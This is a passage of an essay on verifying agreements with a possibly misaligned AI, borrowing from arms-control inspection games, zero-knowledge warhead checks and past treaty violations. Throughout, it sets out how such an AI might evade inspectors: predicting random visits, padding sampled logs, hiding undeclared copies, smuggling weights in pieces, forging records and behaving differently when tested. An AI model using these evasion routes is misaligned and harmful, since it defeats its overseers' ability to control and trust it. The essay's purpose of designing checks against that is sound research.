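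An AI also has to be well informed to trust an offer, because developers can feed it false information. So this remedy needs an AI that knows enough to see that the offer is real but not enough to see which parts of its work nobody can judge, and there may be few such AIs.

An AI that knows the auditors' methods still risks being caught. If auditors choose a tenth of its work at random for close study, it may know the rate but not which tenth. Later verification also helps, because an AI that knows the best tools of 2028 perfectly can still only guess what people will be able to find in its records in 2035. Neither helps against sabotage that people would never recognise, however long they looked.

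### A window that may be short

Deals are worthwhile only while the AI is moderately powerful, much as Goldstein argued about agreements in general. A company that can fully control its AI gets honest work without a deal. For the upper limit, Nardo has in mind something like "Claude-5 or −6, not −100".

In Redwood's scenario the two models are nine months apart. Redwood expects a misaligned AI's prospects to improve drastically once it can do all of the company's AI research itself, partly because people would then lose much of their oversight. If progress is fast, the company may have only a few months to discover that it needs a deal, agree on terms and get what the AI promised, whereas governments took years to negotiate most of the treaties that limited their missiles.

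*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that the right training could keep the window open for longer. An AI that cares little for vast gains would accept a deal even if it thought a takeover would probably succeed, as long as it thought it was even more likely to be paid. The weaker AI could be an older model or the same model earlier in its training, when it had more reason to suspect that any chance to rebel was a test.

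Promises that people can check immediately work best when time is short, because the AI can deliver a list of back doors in an afternoon, while a promise of restraint has to hold for years. In either case, it would help for the company to draft the terms, set up the foundation and train its auditors before it has a misaligned AI to negotiate with.

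## Can a weaker inspector catch a stronger party?

Much of the disagreement about agreements with an AI is over this question. Arms control researchers faced a milder form of it, since a country always knows more about its own weapons than the inspectors do. They used game theory to choose inspections that nobody could predict. Decades later, two physicists and a computer scientist borrowed a method from cryptography for testing a claim with random choices. Both methods can work against an opponent of any intelligence, but an AI could attack the conditions they depend on.

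### Dresher's inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who cannot look everywhere and an inspectee who might gain by cheating. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, worked out an early one in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). He had in mind an inspector who may examine only a limited number of items from an assembly line, or of suspicious tremors under a nuclear test ban. Economists and engineers have since applied such games to auditing and pollution control, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

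In Dresher's game the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspectee can count the visits as they happen. Suppose there are two months and one visit. The inspectee gains 1 if it cheats and gets away with it, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it behaves. If the inspector always came in the same month, the inspectee could safely cheat in the other. The inspector's best plan is to use the visit in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise save it for the second. An inspectee that cheats in the first month then gains 1 two times in three and loses 1 the other time, for an average gain of 1/3. If it waits, there is a one-in-three chance that the inspector has already used the visit and it can cheat freely in the second month. Otherwise it behaves, so its average gain is again 1/3.

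A much cleverer inspectee would do no better, because intelligence doesn't help predict a die roll. Game theorists call the inspector's plan a min-max strategy because it minimizes the opponent's best possible result.

The mathematician Bernhard von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a formula for longer games. With *n* periods, *m* visits and a loss of *b* for getting caught, an inspectee that wants to cheat once can expect to gain

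C(*n* − 1, *m*) ÷ [C(*n*, 0)*b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1)*b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. For four visits spread over twelve months, the formula gives these results:

| Loss if caught, against a gain of 1 | Chance of a visit in the first month | Cheat's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.10 |

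The cheat's average gain equals the chance that the inspector's visits run out before the year does, since a patient cheat can behave until then. When the penalty is heavy, the inspector can visit less often early on and keep more visits for December. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number. This would be the better choice for the data-centre agreement, where the AI would run all year, because the AI could never be sure that no visits remained.

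In 1966 the game theorist Michael Maschler showed that an inspector does better still by announcing the odds of a visit and sticking to them. Suppose an inspector visits at random each day with probability *p*. An AI that would gain 1 by cheating undetected and lose 4 by getting caught can expect (1 − *p*) − 4*p* from cheating, which is negative whenever *p* is above 20 percent. Announcing a 21 percent chance would therefore be enough to make it behave. Without that commitment, an inspector who sees the AI nearly always behave is tempted to cut back on visits that look wasteful, which would make cheating worthwhile again. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on this idea, points out that inspectees obey the rules in the vast majority of cases and that both sides want to avoid false alarms. Games in which one side's loss is always the other's gain leave out both facts.

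Von Stengel also lets the inspectee cheat repeatedly, with each success worth a different amount. His example is a thief who steals nuclear material a little at a time, where the last theft completes a bomb. An AI smuggling out its weights in pieces would be similar, because the pieces are worth little until it has nearly all of them. The inspector's best odds of visiting at each point depend only on how much time and how many visits remain, so the inspector doesn't need to know whether earlier thefts succeeded. But this holds only if the penalty grows in proportion to what the next success is worth. People could not arrange that for the last piece of the weights, since the most they can take from the AI is what it has in the data centres and the fund.

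All of this assumes that the AI cannot learn the inspector's choice early or influence it. A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a formula with a secret starting value, and an AI that had read this value could predict every future visit. Physical dice avoid this problem, but the AI could still learn the result from a flight booking, a calendar or the system that issues visitors' badges. People could reduce this risk by rolling the dice as late as possible, preferably at the door. They would also have to accept every result, because an inspector who rolls again when a site is inconvenient creates a pattern that the AI could find.

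### A hundred sites and eighteen visits

Suppose the data-centre agreement grew to cover 100 sites and the AI was breaking the rules at five of them. People visit 18 sites at random, as many visits as New START allowed each side in a year. If a visit always reveals a violation, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.64.

There is a 36 percent chance that all five bad sites are among the 82 that inspectors don't visit, so they would catch a cheat 64 percent of the time. That would deter most parties with much to lose.

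Dresher's game and von Stengel's versions of it also assume that a visit always reveals a violation. But an AI that could not predict the visits would put its effort into hiding the violation at the site, so the result would depend on how likely a visit is to find it.

| Chance that a visit reveals the violation | 18 random visits | Visits to all 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 100% |
| 30% | 24% | 83% |
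| 5% | 4% | 23% |

If a visit reveals a violation only 5 percent of the time, inspectors would catch the AI less than one time in four even if they visited every site.

These figures are probably too generous, because they treat each visit as a separate chance to catch the AI. An AI would be likely to use its best trick at all five sites, and the 30 percent might then be the chance that the inspectors understood the trick at all. In that case 18 visits would catch the AI with probability 0.3 × 0.64, or 19 percent, and returning every year would never raise the total above 30 percent. If the visits were separate chances, four years of them would raise it to 67 percent. Inspectors normally make up for weak methods by repeating their visits, but the visits are clearly not separate chances when the inspectors have never imagined the trick.

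*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers how to divide resources between two parties when inspectors can miss violations. If the first hours of a visit find most violations, the inspector should spread effort over both parties. If a visit finds almost nothing until it goes deep, the inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random. An AI that hides things well seems more like the second case. Three deep visits to the hundred sites, each with a 60 percent chance of exposing a violation if there is one, would catch the AI about 9 percent of the time. That is still poor, but twice the rate for 18 quick visits with a 5 percent chance each.

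The AI could also change the list that people sample from. Dresher warned in 1962 that a violator might tamper with the population being sampled to make detection less likely. If the AI persuaded the company to add another 100 compliant sites, the 18 visits would catch it 38 percent of the time instead of 64. New data centres are expensive, but the AI could easily pad a log of computing jobs by splitting its permitted work into millions of tiny jobs and leaving the forbidden work as one large one. Auditors could counter this by sampling chip-hours instead of jobs. A forbidden job that used 1 percent of the chip time would then have a 1 percent chance of coming up in each draw, however the AI split the rest.

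As with a missile kept off New START's lists, no random choice among declared sites would find a rented server that nobody had declared.

### Checking without solving

Better inspection methods would raise the chance that a visit reveals a violation. For some claims, people could skip the visit and ask the stronger party for a proof. This can work for the reason Christiano gave, that checking an answer may be far easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm with a pencil that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the two factors from 8,051 takes longer. If the factors have several hundred digits each, a phone can still multiply them almost instantly, but no existing computer could recover them from the product by any published method.

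In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover random questions instead of reading a finished proof. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls really look different, the friend can always tell. If they are identical, the friend can only guess, as could a far cleverer AI, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the balls look different, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

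The test shows the man only that his friend can tell the balls apart, and the friend could be doing that by a scratch. The test also fails if a mirror behind the man lets the friend see whether he switches the balls. A real scheme can fail in the same ways, by proving a slightly different claim from the one people care about or by letting the prover see the checker's random choices.

Much of an AI's own work can be checked this way. Most of the arithmetic in a large model consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result with far less computation. To test a claim that A × B = C, the checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, works out A × (B × *r*) and C ×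 *r*, and compares the two. They always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if C is wrong. Each test takes about 300 million multiplications. Twenty tests would let a wrong answer through less than once in a million times, using under 1 percent of the computation the original work took.

The AI has to commit to C before it learns *r*, or it could construct a wrong answer that passes. Real chips also round their results, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and an AI might hide something within that tolerance. An ordinary laptop can do 20 such tests in a few seconds, and the company could use one it bought before the AI existed. This partly answers the worry that people would depend on tools the AI had written.

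Cryptographers can extend such proofs to any computation. According to *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, proving knowledge of a message with a given hash could take hours or days of computing. Methods have become much faster since that review, but proving every step of a large model's work has generally taken far more computing than the work itself. For now it would make more sense to prove a random sample of steps, or to rerun a sample of jobs as Cankaya proposes.

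### A warhead that nobody looks at

Nuclear inspectors also face an owner who will not let them look at the object. New START's inspectors only had to count cones on a missile. A treaty that limited stored warheads would need a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy inside a closed container, without revealing how the warhead is built.

For years, most proposals relied on an information barrier, a closed device that measures secret properties of the inspected object, analyses them internally and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* why both sides find it hard to trust the device. The owner has to be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the light depends on a genuine measurement. But the owner will probably have held the device before the inspection,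 with time to rig it. If the inspector held it instead, the owner would worry about a hidden recorder. The electronics make both worries harder to settle, since a tiny change to a chip or a program can be almost impossible to find.

The light must also reliably distinguish warheads from fakes. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a system that would check only whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was at least a certain amount, and whether its mix of isotopes fell within limits. Glaser and his co-authors point out that an owner who knows the thresholds knows exactly which fakes will pass. Comparing each object with a reference warhead is harder to fool but needs much more detailed and secret measurements.

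Their solution was to avoid measuring the secret. They presented it at a conference in 2012 and in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, as Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) recount in a paper on applying it to warheads.

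The 2012 paper explains the method with marbles. Alice has two bags of 30 marbles each, and she wants to show Bob that the bags hold equal numbers without telling him how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine of the pairs and finds that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the marbles. If he finds 442 in both, he knows the bags were equal, but he cannot tell whether they held 30 marbles each or 50. If the bags had held 30 and 20, Alice would have needed a pair of buckets that differed by ten to make the final counts match, and Bob would have missed that pair only one time in ten.

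The warhead version replaces marbles with neutrons. A beam of fast neutrons goes through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point, much as an x-ray picture does. The picture would reveal the design, so the owner preloads the detectors with its exact reverse. If 700 out of 1,200 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead at some point, the owner preloads that detector with a count of 500. After the exposure it reads about 1,200, the same as if nothing had been in front of the beam. When the object matches the reference, every detector reads about 1,200 and the inspector sees a blank picture, with the same random noise as if no object were there.

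An owner with one genuine warhead and one fake might prepare a matching set of detectors for each, so that both pictures came out blank. To prevent this, the inspector chooses which set goes behind which object after the owner has prepared both sets. Half the time the fake gets the wrong set and a pattern appears. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. Being caught also hurts the owner because the pattern reveals part of what it wanted to hide.

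Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under a metal cover. Their seven detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles in an emulsion, with no electronics that could be tampered with. Ten exposures of about four minutes each gave an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the readings varied around that total as chance would predict. The researchers then tested four fakes. A mirror image of the pattern, a pattern with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing all stood out clearly. The fourth, in which aluminium replaced one steel cube, was harder to detect. A matching object would have given a result that unusual about 1.3 percent of the time, and the researchers recommended a stricter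 test or more repetitions for differences that small.

They also worked out the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose an owner presents nine fakes and one genuine reference, with nine sets of detectors prepared for the fakes and one for the reference. The inspector assigns the sets at random, so there is a one in ten chance that the reference gets its own set and every picture is blank. If the test overlooks a mismatch 10 percent of the time in the other cases, the owner escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Running the test twice with fresh detectors would reduce that to under 4 percent.

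The experiment was a demonstration with metal cubes, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports another experiment, which used neutrons at energies where particular isotopes absorb them. This method would help catch a fake with the right shape but the wrong material. Researchers have not yet settled on the best protocol, according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*.

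Marleau and colleagues at Sandia raised a problem that better detectors would not solve. The test shows only that the objects match each other, so a row of empty containers would pass. Someone must know by other means that the reference is real, for instance because inspectors chose it from a deployed missile and have watched it ever since. Even so, the group thought the inspector's late choice was one of the most valuable parts of the proposal and would work with almost any measuring instrument.

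The detectors themselves could still be fakes. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes giving each detector an internal structure that responds to laser light in its own way. The inspector holds a list of laser settings and the response each should produce. At the inspection she picks a few settings at random, and the owner has to produce the matching responses. This protects against an owner who cannot copy the structure, but nobody could be sure that an AI, which might be better at physics than the inspector, could not copy it.

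### What an AI could prove

The company in the data-centre agreement owns the buildings, so it would not need blank pictures. It could still run random checks on an account the AI had already committed to. This works when the claim is precise and concerns something people can get hold of.

A weaker inspector can check some of a stronger party's claims. If an AI says that a particular model produced a given answer from a given input, people can test this by rerunning the job or using a method like Freivalds's algorithm. They can also check an inventory. If the AI says that a hall contains 8,000 chips with certain serial numbers, inspectors can pick 200 of the numbers at random and look for those chips, provided the numbers are hard to forge.

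An inspector can test whether a machine still holds the weights by filling its storage with random data and then asking for randomly chosen stretches back. No program can compress truly random data, so a 10-terabyte server that secretly kept 500 gigabytes of weights would have to discard about 5 percent of the data. If the inspector asked for 100 stretches, the chance that all of them missed the gap would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The AI could defeat this test with a disk that nobody knew about, or by moving the weights to another machine during the test, but not by finding a clever way to store the data.

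An AI could also write software and supply a mathematical proof that the software behaves as specified. For example, the proof might show that the program controlling a door never opens it without two human keys. A small program that people wrote and understand can check the proof, however strange its reasoning. The proof guarantees only what is in the specification, which may cover the door but omit a window into the same room.

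Some precise claims are less useful than they sound. Baker's example of a rule that governments might want is that training should stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. The AI could prove that it scored 41 out of 100, since that is a fact about a computation, but this would not prove that it was unable to score 90, because a model can fail on purpose.

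The claim "I have no undeclared copies" is also precise, but it covers every computer in the world. An interactive proof cannot test it, because the checker has nothing to ask about.

An AI cannot prove the claim "I am not planning to defect" until somebody writes down a condition on its weights or calculations that holds exactly when the claim is true. Nobody has done this. People could substitute a condition they can state, such as "this lie detector, run on these calculations, returned 'honest'". The AI could then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the detector returned that answer, but people would still be relying entirely on the detector to tell them whether the AI was planning to defect.

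Comparing an AI with a reference copy would not show that it is honest either. Inspectors could show that a thousand running copies have the same weights as a stored one, much as the neutron test shows that ten containers match. But if the stored copy is planning to defect, so are the rest, and nobody has an AI known to be honest to use as the reference. The comparison would still be useful for showing whether a copy had altered itself since people last examined it.

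So the sceptics are right about promises concerning the AI's intentions, but its intelligence gives it much less of an advantage than they suggest for statements about particular computations and machines. Physical inspections, where people look for a hidden cable, a tampered tap or a server that shouldn't be there, fall between these two cases. Their outcome depends on the first column of the table of visits, and nobody knows which row applies to an AI.

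### Trials against a skilled evader

Trials could supply that number. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a Columbia University study of how an inspection system might enforce a ban on large missiles and other major weapons, is an early precedent. Seymour Melman and his colleagues gave three "Evasion Teams" identical instructions and had each independently devise a plan to defeat the system. The teams included no soldiers or officials. The teams found that producing complicated weapons in secret would be very difficult, even with ingenious methods. One team thought a country would do better to hide its weapons while the inspectors were still setting up, and Melman agreed.

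These were plans on paper, and Melman warned that full-time military professionals had probably devised more than his amateurs could in a short time. A trial for the data-centre agreement could use a real building. One team would receive a small data centre and a goal, such as keeping an unlogged copy of a model running for a month. Another would inspect the site under the proposed rules without knowing whether there was a violation. Some trials would have none, so that the organisers could also count false alarms. The share of violations that inspectors found would replace the guesses of 30 and 5 percent.

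The most useful trials would vary the gap in ability between evaders and inspectors. The evaders could use the strongest available model while the inspectors used one several months older, then one several years older. If the inspectors' success rate hardly changed, that would be evidence against the view that a lead in ability soon makes inspection worthless. If it dropped from 60 percent to 5 as the gap widened, people could estimate how far inspectors can fall behind before inspection stops being useful. The organisers could also compare types of check in the same building. According to the theory, tests of stated computations should remain much more effective than searches of the premises.

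Inspectors who caught 20 violations out of 20 in a trial might still have a true miss rate of almost 14 percent, and they would need about 60 successes in a row to bring that figure down to 5 percent. The suspected AI might hold back its best methods if it played the evader, so human security engineers and models from other companies would have to play that role as well. No trial could include an evader more capable than any that exists, so inspectors would have to extrapolate the results to a stronger AI, with less confidence the larger the gap in ability.

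Melman's finding about timing also suggests that the evaders in the first trial should get several weeks alone with the building and an internet connection before the inspectors arrive, because some of the AI's copies may have escaped before anyone signs an agreement.

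## What inspectors and AI tests have missed

A trial can show how often inspectors find a violation in the building they are searching, but not whether they are searching the right building. Four times between 1972 and 1992, a government hid something important that an agreement covered, and each violation was exposed in a different way. A fifth government, South Africa, had already given up its weapons but had difficulty convincing inspectors that it had.

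### Anthrax, magnets and a radar

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and worked on turning anthrax and plague into weapons. From above, its institutes looked much like ordinary pharmaceutical plants. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years.

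The proof came from insiders. In 1989, 17 years after the signing, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited several of its sites in 1991, but their hosts kept them out of some rooms and denied everything, and they left deeply suspicious but without proof. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States with far more detail. Visits alone would probably not have exposed the work, since these visits proved so little even with Pasechnik's help.

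As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iraq had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, and its declared facilities passed inspection. Meanwhile, its engineers spent most of the 1980s secretly learning to enrich uranium, that is, to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 until the metal can sustain a nuclear explosion.

Western intelligence agencies knew part of this. Robert Kelley, an inspector in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agencies had followed Iraq's purchases for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, for years, and that European newspapers often discussed the purchases. On the third night of the 1991 air campaign, American aircraft bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that was secretly producing refined uranium ore. The Americans had known about the plant, but the IAEA had not. Even the agencies missed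 the scale of Iraq's largest enrichment effort, which separated uranium isotopes with huge electromagnets. The United States had abandoned that method after the Second World War because it cost too much.

After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq's first declaration was a few paragraphs long and described only activities the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks, inspectors began finding hidden facilities and tonnes of undeclared material. But Iraq usually admitted something only after inspectors had found it, and some of the best evidence was on paper. In September 1991 a team guided by American intelligence raided two office buildings and took two progress reports on the bomb out of the country. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had led the weapons programme, fled to Jordan, and Iraqi officials then handed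 over a large batch of documents they had been withholding. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995.

Inspectors also investigated suspected nuclear activity that did not exist. Some samples picked up traces of nuclear material at the IAEA itself, which led to false accusations against Iraq. A dam expert examined a site near Mosul rumoured to be linked to a nuclear project, and French military divers searched the Tigris for the water intakes of a reactor supposedly hidden under a housing complex. Neither search found anything. In early 2003 inspectors could document that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

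The Krasnoyarsk radar was much easier to find. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country, facing outwards, because a large radar deep inside the country might also help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Soviet territory. Moscow could not hide the building, so it falsely claimed that the radar would track spacecraft. It repeated this claim even after letting American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

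The satellites could settle the matter because the rule covered where a radar stood and which way it faced. Both are visible from orbit, as are the silos that SALT I limited.

### A hundred grams of plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in April 1992, and on 4 May it declared its nuclear material. It said it had once separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor. That is too little for even a crude bomb, as Albright (1994) points out in *North Korean Plutonium Production*.

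Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium, the liquid waste from the process, and dust near the sealed boxes where workers had handled the plutonium. Albright later explained that the mix of plutonium isotopes differed between two waste tanks, although it should have matched if both came from the same small batch. Inspectors could also estimate when the plutonium had been separated by measuring its americium-241. Chemical separation removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of about 14 years. North Korea had admitted to one round of separation, in 1990, but the samples pointed to several between 1989 and 1991. By early 1993 the IAEA was convinced that North Korea had separated much more than 100 grams, perhaps enough for one or two weapons.

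In the other cases, the first evidence of a violation came from outside the inspectors' regular work. In North Korea, inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in a declared building. They could do this because undeclared work had left residue on declared equipment, and because the IAEA was using forms of analysis that it had not used before and that North Korea seems not to have expected.

Inspectors then wanted samples from two sites that looked like waste stores. According to the IAEA, North Korea had covered and landscaped one of them the previous autumn, and it refused to let inspectors sample either. The IAEA formally demanded access in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. A decade later the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration. Chemical analysis showed within months that the declaration was false, but never established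 how much plutonium was missing.

### An inspected state that wanted to be believed

South Africa completed its first nuclear device in 1979 and had six by the end of 1989, along with parts for a seventh. It had not joined the NPT, so the weapons broke no treaty. In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction. Technicians melted down the highly enriched uranium, and the country joined the treaty in July 1991. That October it declared several hundred kilograms of the uranium to the IAEA. It did not say what the uranium had been for, and the rules did not require it to.

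Inspectors worked in South Africa for 16 months before de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had once had nuclear weapons, though they had already guessed. The head of the team recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, that there was far too much highly enriched uranium for the country's research reactor. If South Africa had said nothing, the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself. Officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before the announcement.

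The IAEA's main task was to make sure that South Africa had not kept back any of the uranium, and its report *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how the team did this. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and every gram of it that goes into an enrichment plant must come out in the enriched product, the depleted uranium or the waste. If some is missing from the accounts, the plant may have made undeclared weapons material. But there is so much depleted uranium that small measurement errors matter a great deal. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the average uranium-235 content of 250 tonnes of depleted uranium corresponds to 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

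The accounts for the plant that had made the weapons material did not balance at first. The team closed most of the gap by working through thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant was shut down or was losing uranium to unusual chemical reactions. This was possible only because the operators had broken their own rules and kept 15 years of records. Inspectors redid the calculations for those years with hand calculators. Laboratories in several countries dated samples of the paper and ink, and all agreed that the records were genuine. One inspector told PNNL that he had never doubted them, because he came to recognise the habits of the people who had filled them in. To check the dismantled bombs, the team compared numbers on the surviving parts with the logbook for each device.

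The IAEA cautiously reported that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced, and that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. In practice, judging the declaration complete meant that a well-informed team had looked wherever it wanted, with the government's help, and found nothing that contradicted the declaration.

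The rest took much longer to settle. A second enrichment plant's accounts still did not balance in 1993, and Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that work on the country's low-enriched uranium continued. In 2010 the IAEA first formally concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. By then it had lost many of its files on the inspectors' daily work, and Kelley writes that when some turned up in 2008, staff shredded them. The findings would therefore be hard to check today.

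### Correctness, completeness and the Additional Protocol

The expression "correctness and completeness" dates from this period. Participants told PNNL that they worked it out in the office of Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, after arguing over whether a correct declaration was complete by definition. They decided it was not, because a state could describe every item on its list truthfully and still omit others. Inspectors who find an omission know that the declaration is incomplete, but finding none does not prove it complete, however many visits they make.

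Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether countries' declarations were correct, because governments had designed its standard agreements for known facilities. Those agreements also allowed "special inspections" elsewhere, but the agency hardly ever asked for one. Kelley counts two minor exceptions in about fifty years, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the IAEA has in effect lost the right to special inspections by not using it.

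Governments concluded from Iraq's case that this was not enough. After four years of work by the agency's staff, an IAEA committee settled on a stronger model agreement, which became the Additional Protocol of 1997, according to the American government's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. A state that accepts it has to report on places the older agreements did not cover, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges but hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere else in the country, although the state may offer a substitute if it cannot provide access.

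As under New START, a longer declaration also forces a cheat to tell more lies. Iran accepted these rules for a time, and inspectors who took samples at three suspect sites there found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. The inspectors had received tips about at least some of the sites. Baker found no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret nuclear fuel plant while under the protocol, so he considers it nearly untested against that kind of cheating. In 2021, 132 states had both agreements in force, and the IAEA had not finished assessing whether 60 of them had undeclared material or activities.

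### Found on the list, missed off it

| Case | What the state concealed | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A weapons programme in a civilian organisation | About 17 years from the signing | Defectors |
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment | Most of a decade | A lost war, then seized and surrendered documents |
| Krasnoyarsk | The purpose of a radar | Seen during construction, admitted six years later | Satellites |
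| North Korea | How much plutonium it had separated | Months after the declaration | Chemical analysis |
| South Africa | Weapons it had already dismantled | 16 months after inspections began | Its own announcement |

Inspectors have done well at the sites that states declared. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive agreements. Iraq planned to do so after it invaded Kuwait, but dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Governments that wanted a bomb generally built secret plants elsewhere, which suggests that they took the inspectors seriously. Iran, Libya and Syria built facilities that the IAEA failed to notice under its older agreements. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's in 2002, although some analysts think American intelligence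 had told the IAEA first.

This record is biased because it includes only secrets that came out. Baker gives two reasons to think few others remain. Governments usually want other states to know about a weapon meant to deter them, and new leaders often reveal what old ones hid. Neither reason applies to an AI with an undeclared copy. The copy is more useful if nobody knows about it, and no new leader will take over and reveal it. So the nuclear record probably makes hidden copies look easier to find than they would be.

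### Which routes an AI leaves open

An AI whose copies all share its goals may have no defectors. A different AI system is a more promising informer, because it may have different goals and want what people can offer. But Pasechnik was useful because he worked inside the programme, whereas another AI would know about an undeclared copy only if that copy had traded with it, shared a machine with it or asked it for help.

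People could still offer a reward to any AI or person who reported such a copy. They would not need to trust the informer, since they could check the reported address. The offer would also make it risky for the hidden copy to deal with outsiders, including whoever rents it a server. If Yudkowsky is right that very capable AIs would side with each other against people, the reward would attract only humans and weaker systems.

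Inspectors gained their access in Iraq through war. People already have that kind of access to the dozen data centres, but not to machines belonging to strangers. Iraq offers a practical lesson for the machines people control. Inspectors there were so afraid of losing their mandate that they destroyed centrifuge parts before studying them, and Kelley thinks valuable intelligence was permanently lost. A company that caught one version of its AI cheating might also want to delete it immediately. It would do better to disconnect that version from every network and keep its weights and logs.

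Satellites would help find an undeclared site only if it were the size of a data centre. The North Korean case is more encouraging, because it suggests looking for physical or digital traces of hidden activity that people can examine. A hidden copy that earned money online would have to answer customers, and its answers might resemble those of the company's saved copy. Investigators could put the same few hundred unusual questions to a suspicious online service and to the saved copy, then compare the replies. A cautious copy could disguise its style or learn a new one through further training. It would also be harder to surprise than North Korea was, since it may have read everything published about such tests. Investigators would therefore have some reason to keep a few of their methods unpublished and off any computer the AI can reach.

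South Africa's approach is the least useful for checking an AI, although an AI that was keeping its promise would have strong reason to follow it. The inspectors believed the operating records because people had written them over 15 years for other purposes, and forging them would have taken enormous effort. An AI could produce 15 years of records in an afternoon, with different habits for each invented clerk. It could convince people only with evidence it had no chance to write, such as electricity bills, a network provider's traffic records, or hashes of its logs that someone else had stored when the logs were made.

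### Models that recognise a test

Even at a declared site, inspectors learn less if the other side behaves differently while they are there. Russian commanders always knew when American inspectors were on the base, but they could not change the number of warheads on a missile in time, whereas an AI can change its behavior from one moment to the next.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares a model that behaves well only under observation to malware that can detect a sandbox, a sealed environment where analysts study suspicious programs. The malware does nothing in the sandbox and acts only when it reaches a real target.

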